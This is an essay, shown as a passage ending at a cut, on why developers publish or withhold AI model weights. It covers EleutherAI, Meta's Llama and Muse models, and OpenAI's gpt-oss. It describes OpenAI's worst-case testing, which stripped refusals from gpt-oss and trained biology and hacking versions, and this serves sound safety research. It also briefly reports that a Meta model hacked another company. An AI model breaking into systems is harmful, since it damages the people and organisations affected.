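EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord whose members wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, had withheld his own copy of GPT-2 the year before. EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters. EleutherAI (2022) released the weights for download on 9 February 2022, and a full paper followed in April.

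The cloud company CoreWeave donated the computing power. Training took 96 graphics processors about 76 days, but the finished model could run on a pair of high-end gaming cards. EleutherAI believed the model was the largest of its type that anyone could download. It was weaker than the best version of GPT-3, averaging 49% on a set of language tests against GPT-3's 54%.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) observed in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that research groups habitually trained large models and wrote papers about them without releasing the models. The main reason these groups gave was that public access would cause harm. Black and colleagues took this concern seriously but thought it flawed.

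Black and colleagues argued first that access prevents harm, because researchers need to examine a model to find its faults. Some of this work cannot be done through a programming interface. Mechanistic interpretability, for instance, tries to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a model, which requires the weights. EleutherAI also published copies of the model saved after every 1,000 steps of training, so that others could study how its abilities developed. Black and colleagues could point to several papers that earlier public models had made possible, which makes this the best-supported of their arguments.

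Black and colleagues also argued that withholding models from the public leaves them with the governments and companies most able to do large-scale harm. They noted that developers who opposed release did not propose to stop using the models themselves. This argument is less convincing, because it compares a company or government with "a random individual", when open release gives the model to a great many individuals. Developers also did not always keep their models to themselves, since OpenAI sold access to GPT-3.

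Finally, they argued that this model would add little, because the organisations pushing hardest for more powerful AI already had better models, and the most valuable discovery, that larger models work better, was public. Leahy had argued this more strongly in a 2021 post for EleutherAI, estimating that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed others how simple such a model was to build. He also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm from such technology, and thought nobody could keep it from them.

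Leahy gave no data for either figure. If he was right, the marginal risk of releasing GPT-NeoX-20B was tiny, though EleutherAI could still have ended up in a misuse story.

Leahy wrote that EleutherAI would not release a model with one quadrillion parameters, 50,000 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B, because nobody could know what such a system might do. Black and colleagues also said that their case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B depended on the circumstances. They weighed harm to society and the speed of AI research, but did not treat damage to EleutherAI's reputation as a reason to withhold the model. In the release announcement, EleutherAI gave caveats that Google could hardly have attached to a chatbot launch: it advised against putting the model into a product without careful thought, and asked people to forgive its bugs because "we do this in our free time".

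### A death linked to an earlier EleutherAI model

In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after talking for several weeks to a chatbot made by the company Chai, which had built it from GPT-J, an open-weight model EleutherAI published in 2021. The man was using the product much as Chai intended, so this wasn't misuse in the usual sense, but it shows how a model's publisher can be blamed for a product that another organisation builds from it.

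The Brussels Times ran the headline *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), although ChatGPT had no part in the death and the article itself named EleutherAI's GPT-J. Rianlan, a founder of Chai, the company that had altered the model, told Vice's technology site Motherboard that blaming EleutherAI's model would not be accurate, because Chai had done all the work of making the chatbot more emotional and engaging.

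A single case can't establish a pattern, and this one did not drive EleutherAI away from open release. The group had become a non-profit institute earlier that year, and by late 2026 it counted more than 100 million downloads of its models. It now also works on safeguards that survive fine-tuning of open-weight models.

### How a developer's size changes the decision

The clearest difference between Google and EleutherAI was how much money a failure could cost them. If distrust of a chatbot had cost Google 1% of its $149 billion search business (the 1% is invented), the loss would have been about $1.5 billion. EleutherAI sold nothing, so the same failure would have cost it no revenue. As in the earlier worked example, two developers can face the same chance of a bad story and make opposite decisions because the story would cost them different amounts.

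Release was also worth more to EleutherAI than to Google. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's lead authors, told the US Senate that EleutherAI's founders felt the decision not to release GPT-3 was stifling research. Withholding their own model would have defeated the purpose of making it. Google could keep LaMDA private and still use the technology in search.

Google also had more to fear from regulators than EleutherAI, a group of volunteers that faced no comparable cases. Google was already facing inquiries and lawsuits over anti-competitive behaviour, and in its slides it predicted more pressure to regulate AI because of misinformation, bias and copyright. An embarrassing chatbot could have hurt its standing with officials who were already investigating it for other reasons. Fame probably matters too, because stories about well-known companies attract more readers, and the Belgian headline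 suggests that a famous name can attract undeserved blame.

But being small does little to protect a company that has customers. Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, was meant to escape the brand risk of a large company. It later settled lawsuits over teenage suicides linked to its chatbots, as Harrison Dupré reported in 2026. One scandal can ruin a company with only one product, whereas Google lost $100 billion of market value in a day and continued with Bard.

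EleutherAI didn't have this fear, but that also had a drawback, because the public had to rely on the group's own judgement about what was safe to publish. The stakes were low with GPT-NeoX-20B because stronger models already existed. If large companies hold back more dangerous models for fear of bad headlines, developers with less to lose may be the ones who decide whether to publish something similar.

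## Meta's Llama models from 2023 to 2026

Meta is about as famous as Google, and regulators watch both closely. By the reasoning Google's leaders gave their staff in 2022, Meta should have kept its language models closed. Instead it published a series of Llama models from 2023 to 2025, despite bad coverage. In 2026 it kept its best models closed while publishing the weights of weaker ones. Meta's decisions therefore provide several tests of the argument within one company.

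### The leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. Meta was less secretive than Google had been about LaMDA, but less open than EleutherAI. Three months earlier, Meta had withdrawn the public demo of another model, Galactica. It may have wanted a smaller audience this time, though that is a guess.

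The restriction lasted about a week. Somebody then leaked the weights, and they appeared on the message board 4chan and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. LLaMA became the most capable language model that anyone could download, and Meta could not recall it, just as it could not have recalled a deliberate release.

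### What the senators alleged

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) argued that the leak did not excuse Meta, because the company had protected the weights so lightly that it should have known they would spread. They added that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They also found its documentation sparse compared with what OpenAI had published about its closed models.

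Their main evidence, they wrote, was that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA would write it. LLaMA would also answer requests involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

The senators had much less evidence of actual misuse. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they built from LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. For serious harm, the senators cited other companies' models, saying people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic fakes of real people and ChatGPT to produce malware, fraud and obscene content involving children. This is a clear case of spillover, in which one developer is held responsible for what people did with another's model. The ChatGPT examples were also awkward for the senators'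 argument because ChatGPT was closed, though they argued that a company can at least update a closed model when people abuse it.

Blumenthal and Hawley also saw benefits in openness, writing that it allows research and testing that closed systems make difficult and could keep a few companies from dominating AI.

In the letter, the senators asked Meta nine questions and gave it nine days to answer. They asked what risks Meta had assessed, how it had vetted researchers, whether it had tracked LLaMA's use in fraud and spam, whether it had considered offering access through a programming interface, and whether it had a policy on when a model should not be public. The last two questions were about whether Meta trained its AI on its users' personal data. The senators also reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.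 A company with Meta's history can expect criticism of a new model to revive old complaints, a problem EleutherAI's volunteers did not have.

Meta lost some political goodwill over LLaMA, a release it had tried to restrict, before anyone had documented a serious misuse of the model. OpenAI had similarly attracted alarming headlines with GPT-2. An executive could conclude from this that a company should never share its weights, or equally that partial restriction brings the blame for an open release and few of its benefits.

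Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told staff at a company-wide meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach to AI research". According to VentureBeat's headline, experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

### The wave of disinformation that people expected

Days after the leak, and three months before the senators wrote, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published an essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute questioning whether much misuse would follow. They pointed out that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, had been public for years. They could find no documented case of malicious use apart from a research study, although experts had long predicted a wave of it.

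Kapoor and Narayanan thought it unlikely that malicious misuse was happening unreported, because the press had reported plenty of misuse that wasn't malicious. Students had cheated on homework, machine-written submissions had overrun a science-fiction magazine, and the news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors. They classed these as attempts to save time or make money without intending to harm the recipient. The distinction matters for open release because a closed model can refuse to write propaganda but can't distinguish a student's essay from any other essay.

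They also argued on economic grounds that making lies easier to write doesn't help a propagandist much, because lies already take little effort and writing them isn't the main difficulty. Spammers may even prefer clumsy messages, because sceptical readers ignore them. The few people who answer are the most likely to fall for the fraud, so the spammer wastes less time on the rest.

Relying on reports to measure misuse has a weakness, because fluent fakes can go unnoticed, as they might have with GPT-2, while a magazine editor who receives hundreds of bad stories complains. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they could be wrong and proposed that people lower their estimate of the risk if reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent a few months after the leak. They took no position on whether companies should publish their models.

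Early evidence of serious misuse of LLaMA was thin. Three months after the model leaked, senators had every reason to cite a fraud or propaganda campaign run on it, but the example they cited involved Tinder. Later evidence is more mixed. Meta said in December 2024 that AI-generated content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian influence network was writing articles for its fake news websites with uncensored models built on Llama 3, which it ran on its own computers. This was the malicious use people had feared, and the network chose an open model over Western companies' hosted services. But it was a single operation, and it appeared two years after the leak.

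### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta published Llama 2 for general download and allowed businesses to build products with it. Zuckerberg's two main reasons were that open technology lets more developers build things and that it becomes safer because more people can find and fix faults.

Meta had also done much of what the senators found missing from the first release. It trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, described its safety tests at length and published a list of forbidden uses. It held back a version with 34 billion parameters because it hadn't had time to test it enough for harmful behaviour. Six weeks is too short to train and test a family of models, so Meta had probably settled its plans before the letter arrived, though it could still have cancelled or delayed the release.

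Zuckerberg gave fuller reasons, several of them commercial, in an essay of July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1. He had disliked building phone apps under Apple's rules and didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Selling access to models also wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue. On misuse, he argued that a model should be judged by whether it added to the harm people could do with a search engine, a measure known as marginal risk. He also doubted that closing models would keep them from China, because foreign spies could steal a file small enough to fit on a memory stick.

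### ChatBIT

Less than four months later, on 1 November 2024, Reuters published the kind of story that the argument predicts. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer questions on military subjects. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it for gathering and processing intelligence. They wrote that it might later help with strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

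Meta's terms forbade military use, so this was misuse by the company's own standard, but it is unclear whether it did any harm. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance. They didn't say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters couldn't confirm what it could do. They had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words or word fragments used to train most language models. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, but her doubt about how much the researchers had achieved was reasonable.

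Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company who had used Llama 2 in work on jamming enemy electronics from the air, and another on using Llama for police intelligence. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, said the ChatBIT paper was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to exploit open models. There was good evidence of interest in these models, but almost none that they had provided a military benefit.

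Open release may not have been responsible. Pomfret and Pang called the model Llama 2 but dated it to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* called it Llama-13B, which also suggests the first version. Meta had never offered that version to the general public. If the researchers used it, they either got it from the leak or received Meta's approval as academics, and the story is about a restricted release that failed. Few readers would have noticed the difference. GZERO Media wrote that Chinese researchers had been able to build the tool "because of Meta's openness".

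Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". This was true, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the policy on people who already had the weights. Meta's other answer, from Pineau, was more relevant: the model was probably not much good. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave Reuters an argument that helped Meta more than either. He said he didn't see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because its best scientists already worked so closely with American ones. If he was right, the marginal risk of publishing Llama was small.

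The coverage spread from Meta to open models generally. Eight months later RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited ChatBIT when it urged governments to pay closer attention to military uses of open-source AI.

On 4 November, the Monday after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It presented this as a way for America to lead in AI. Arranging a list of defence contractors takes longer than a weekend, so the report can't have caused the decision, though it may have affected the timing. The announcement gave Meta a good reply to the charge that it was arming China, because it could point to its support for the US military. Meta could have reduced access to protect its reputation, but it sought political goodwill by extending access instead. The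 following April, it published the weights of Llama 4.

### Zuckerberg becomes more careful

The first public sign of a retreat from open release came on 30 July 2025 in *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's statement on AI that would surpass human ability. Zuckerberg wrote that such systems would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", but he repeated that Meta should share the benefits as widely as possible. He did not mention leaks, senators or ChatBIT.

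According to Inside Telecom's *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream*, a Meta spokesperson played down the change, saying the company planned to keep releasing leading open models, had never released everything it developed, and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models". Meta did not release the Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters, which supports the claim about its past practice.

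By that summer, Llama had received a middling reaction from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta had also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Any of these could have led Meta to reconsider giving away its best models, with or without new worries about safety.

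### Which Muse models are open

The new laboratory replaced Llama with a family of models called Muse. Meta kept the first, Muse Spark, closed in April 2026 but said it hoped to open later versions (Quartz, 2026). By mid-October, Meta had published the weights of two Muse language models.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Early August | Not at first; since 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open |
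| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Not at launch; Meta had not decided |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | No |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Meta describes it as an open-weight model for agents on a user's own machine, which may need access to private files and messages. Meta published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, one of the least restrictive in common use.

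Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model whose weights Meta had promised in August. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says that two Apple desktop computers can run it, far less equipment than the largest Llama needed in 2024. When a strong model needs less equipment, more people can run it where nobody can monitor them, which makes the argument's first premise more plausible than it was for earlier Llama models.

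Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that the model met the thresholds for severe risks in the company's own safety framework. Users can remove that training by fine-tuning, and Meta recommended a fine-tuning tool for the model in its announcement.

Meta offers the two Muse Wonder models through its programming interface and called them its most capable in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Three days later, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, explained why Meta would keep their weights private. He said that Meta would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities", as Constantin reports in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026).

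### Safety, reputation, competition or cost

In Wang's phrase, "capabilities" may repeat the point about safety, since a more capable model can do more damage, or it may mean that Meta wants to keep its models' best abilities to itself.

Safety is the explanation with the most support in what Meta's leaders say. Zuckerberg cited it in 2025 and Wang in 2026, and the company tests models against a written framework before release. Meta's releases fit too, because it publishes weaker models and withholds stronger ones. But Wang's rule depends on how a model ranks among Meta's own models, and a company worried only about what a model could do would probably set a fixed limit on ability. Under Wang's rule, Meta can publish this year's best model next year, when it has a better one, even if the older model is still as dangerous. The delay may still make people safer if defenders use the time to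 fix weaknesses. Zuckerberg made a similar proposal in August 2026, suggesting that laboratories give the US government early copies of new models so that it can protect important computer systems.

Zuckerberg made that proposal in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay which mainly argues that spreading powerful AI widely is safer than concentrating it. He argues that if one person had an expert AI hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair flaws, and computers would become more secure. The argument is strongest where defenders act at least as fast as attackers. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes much longer than a software update. For biology, Zuckerberg favours controlling dangerous materials over restricting knowledge,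 and notes that harmful compounds have been within reach of bad actors for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that critics derided the essay as fantastical.

Zuckerberg also writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He had made similar remarks in an interview, and Constantin thought Meta's October policy was nearly the opposite of them. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because people can pay to use Muse Wonder even though they can't download it. But under Zuckerberg's own theory, Meta keeps more power over that model than over one it has published.

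There is little evidence that Meta closed its models out of fear for its reputation, and no public statement by Meta gives that reason. Its actions after bad coverage are more informative. A wider release followed the senators' letter, and an offer to the US military and another open model followed the ChatBIT report. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that days after one of Meta's models hacked another company, Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and sees that as a good thing. Ordinary Chinese developers are not the PLA, but Meta would probably have avoided the subject if it were still troubled by the ChatBIT report.

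None of these stories was catastrophic, so we can't tell from them how Meta would respond to a death or a large attack. Meta may also have been unusually hard to embarrass. Its advertising business had survived years of bad press about privacy and elections, and one more critical story about an AI model would have changed few people's opinion of Meta. The company seems to have been more troubled by its reputation for falling behind. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) called its AI strategy "struggling".

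Competition explains more of the record, including the openness. While Meta trailed its rivals, free models attracted developers and set it apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sold access. Its licence already showed some concern about rivals by requiring any service with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for permission. In the 2026 essay Zuckerberg writes that companies copy each other's innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". A laboratory that believes this has a strong reason not to publish the weights of its best models. Meta also began selling access to its models in 2026, so it could no longer say, as Zuckerberg had in 2024, that giving models away cost it no sales. The timing also fits, since Meta announced on a Monday that Muse Wonder had reached the level of the best models, and on the Thursday Wang stated the policy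 of keeping such models closed.

The fit isn't perfect, because Meta also closed the original Muse Spark in April, when it was still behind. Concern about China, on the other hand, favors open release. Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world, and Wang says most of the world's AI will run on open models, which should be American. Publishing a strong model while keeping a stronger one for sale serves both aims. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* adds that open models help Meta get its AI onto computers that other companies make.

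European law may play a small part. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some paperwork, unless a model poses "systemic risk". Constantin observes that Meta's division between open and closed models follows this line. Glimmer seems a good candidate for the exemption because its licence is permissive. But the law probably doesn't explain why Meta published Muse Spark Open, which seems unlikely to qualify because its licence limits commercial use and a model of that size may well count as a systemic risk.

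There is little direct evidence on whether cost led Meta to close its best models. Meta's spending gives it a reason to seek revenue from them, but neither Zuckerberg's essays nor Wang's explanation cites expense as a reason for closing them. Staff time is a more concrete possible reason, because an open release needs its own safety training, documentation and software for other people's machines. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which implies that the pause was partly due to rebuilding.

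Two passages in the same essay leave room for a single incident to matter more in the future. Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Directors have a duty to protect the company, so they may give more weight to a possible scandal than a founder who believes in openness would. Zuckerberg also wrote that if harmful examples of biological or chemical misuse began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy".

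## OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025: a release justified by testing for misuse

OpenAI published the weights of two language models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025, six days after Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In between, it had sold access to closed models, and in 2024 it explained to the US government why it did so.

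### What OpenAI told the NTIA

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, asked for views on AI models with widely available weights. OpenAI (2024) replied that it had offered GPT-3 only through a programming interface because selling access helped pay for its research and because hosting the model let it respond when people misused it.

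OpenAI's best evidence for the second reason was a recent case in which it worked with Microsoft to catch state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and disrupted their operations. If the hackers had downloaded the models, they could have run them on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. Hosting is also better for publicity. OpenAI could present this misuse as a success for its monitoring, whereas the publisher of an open model would probably learn of such an operation from somebody else's report.

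OpenAI also saw significant benefits in open weights, which let academics study a model's internals, users run it on their own devices, and developers adapt it in ways its makers didn't think of. It added that many companies publish weights to help with "brand, recruiting" and to build a following among developers. The argument about misuse stories is that openness can hurt a company's reputation, but OpenAI listed reputation as a benefit and did not mention bad publicity as a reason to stay closed.

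OpenAI also conceded that its greater control over hosted models had made little difference so far, because even its most capable models were not especially risky. That weakens safety as a reason for keeping those models closed and makes revenue look like a more important one. However, OpenAI argued that watching real use had taught it about dangers that laboratory tests would not reveal.

OpenAI recommended that, for future open releases, developers test the versions of a model that malicious users could create, including fine-tuned ones. It followed this advice itself a year later.

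### Two delays

Sam Altman changed OpenAI's public position in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, a strong open-weight model. He told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, according to the programmer Simon Willison. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that an open model was not its highest priority. By April OpenAI was promising to release an open model within months. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that start-ups and other developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (Willison, 2025).

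OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In June Altman delayed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", which Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* took as good news. On 11 July he delayed it again for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Gizmodo reported his reason, that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". His colleague Aidan Clark made the same point in terms of retiring old models, writing "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

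Altman's reason applies to every open release, and it would worry a company equally whether it feared bad headlines or actual harm. The tests OpenAI published are better evidence of what it feared, because they covered biological weapons and serious cyberattacks and would have been a poor way to look for embarrassing output.

### Training the model to be dangerous

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that this is the wrong measure, since a determined attacker will modify the model first. They set out to build the most dangerous possible version of gpt-oss before anyone else could.

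OpenAI used the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. It imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model this good from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. It produced a version that almost never refused, then trained further versions for biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology version on expert material and to make better use of a web browser. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept all these versions private.

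The two comparisons that mattered were with a fixed level of danger and with open-weight models that anyone could already download. The fixed level was "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a reference point. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

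| Test | Modified gpt-oss and o3 | Modified gpt-oss and other open models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | About level | About level with Kimi K2 | Better than the models (80% by consensus) |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | o3 better | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Better than the models (median 42%) |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | o3 better | Clearly better than all three | The best fifth scored above 36.4%; every model scored lower |
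| Long questions on biological threats | o3 better | No clear difference | About 20%; modified gpt-oss scored higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 | No overall figure |
| Professional hacking challenges | o3 3 points higher | Not compared | OpenAI expected a professional to solve most |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared | OpenAI expected a professional to solve all |

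The outside biology tests came from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. These tests compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1, because the other two open models came out too late.

In biology, the modified model answered written questions well but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Further training improved its biology scores substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The original model already attempted every task, and most of its failures came from ordinary problems such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

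OpenAI's training may have fallen short of the worst case. OpenAI used small datasets and fairly simple tools, and it did not try restoring the dangerous material it had filtered out of the original training data. But it also did not modify the other open models in the same way. Their worst versions were probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, so the comparison likely overstates how much danger gpt-oss added.

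OpenAI had also roughly halved the biology data in several of the original training datasets. This seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained with the full amount. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, so the result doesn't show that thorough filtering would fail.

Most of the biology tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and none involved a person in a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI needed some evidence of safety to justify the release, and the best it could offer was that a serious search for danger had found little.

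### The rule behind the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release, but did not present them as a formula. The rule they imply is roughly this. Let M be the ability of the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make, H the level at which OpenAI calls a model High, and B the ability of the best open-weight model already available. The company publishes the weights if

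M < H, and M is not much greater than B

The threshold H limits the total danger, and the comparison with B limits the marginal risk.

Judging a release by whether any misuse story might occur would give a very different answer. By the formula in the worked example at the start, a model with enough users is almost certain to produce one, so it would fail that test even if the worst misuse was a fraudulent email. OpenAI's rule ignores the number of users, smaller harms and reputational loss. It would stop a model that had only a few dozen users but could guide a novice through making a pathogen, while allowing one that thousands of people used for fraud.

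OpenAI may still have cared about its reputation. A published test gives a company a better defense in a scandal than saying it had expected no harm. But if OpenAI had refused to accept any risk of a bad story, no test result could have justified the release.

OpenAI's framework is stricter for open models than for closed ones. OpenAI had recently treated a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and still released it, because the framework allows the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards. The publisher of an open model can't rely on safeguards that users can remove, so a High classification is close to a ban on publishing the weights.

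### A baseline that moves

Özcan and colleagues accept that OpenAI's approach "may seem sensible", but object that the baseline it depends on keeps changing. It changed during OpenAI's tests, when two other companies released models that made releasing gpt-oss easier to justify. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally stronger. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

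Many small increases in risk could add up to a level that nobody would have approved at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that High begins at 80 points and the best open model scores 60. Each developer publishes a model 3 points better than the last and truthfully reports a small marginal risk. The seventh model scores 81. Wallace and colleagues raise the same problem and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The threshold answers this objection, and would stop the release of the seventh model in this example, as long as developers apply it and don't move it.

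But it would stop only a developer that had such a threshold. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. The least careful developer can therefore raise the baseline for everyone else. OpenAI could reply that those models would still be available if it held back gpt-oss. This is a good argument about marginal risk but a weaker reason to release another model, since gpt-oss then becomes part of the baseline for the next developer.

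OpenAI also never set a numerical threshold for "significantly". Wallace and colleagues conceded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and the modified model was clearly better than competing open models at one kind of laboratory troubleshooting. A stricter reader of the same scores might have counted that as significant.

The rule has a gap that gpt-oss did not expose, because it passed both tests. The tests would conflict if someone else published a model that reached High. A second model of equal ability would then add little danger, so the comparison would allow its release, but it would still be above the threshold. Such a conflict is no longer a remote possibility. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open models about four months behind closed ones in September 2026, and OpenAI had by then been treating some of its closed models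 as High in biology for more than a year.

### The developer judged itself

Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI relied on an internal framework without external oversight. OpenAI did ask for outside advice. It gave an early draft of the paper and details of its data to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then held a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting whose answers a model could not find online.

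This review was limited. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before it was published. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, which was outside its remit. It was fairly satisfied with OpenAI's changes, and judged that the company had carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations.

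The other urgent recommendation was to have clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had set them. This is the most serious criticism, because the reply to the moving baseline depends on the threshold. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High, or whether OpenAI would have drawn the line in the same place if gpt-oss had scored higher.

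METR also noted that OpenAI had not asked about better-funded actors. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the result, which somebody else could then misuse. OpenAI's test did not cover a start-up's budget or the possibility of one party misusing a model that another had retrained. Zhang argues that developers should state in advance how much skill, money and time they assume an attacker has. OpenAI did this better than most, so METR could identify what it had left out.

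The ICLR conference later accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, so other researchers have examined the method too, but nobody outside OpenAI had a say in the release. By contrast, OpenAI released the closed model GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after a review by the US government (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). GPT-5.6 was a newer model, and official attitudes had changed in the meantime. Still, OpenAI alone decided to release gpt-oss, even though it couldn't switch that model off afterwards as it could GPT-5.6.

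### Modified copies

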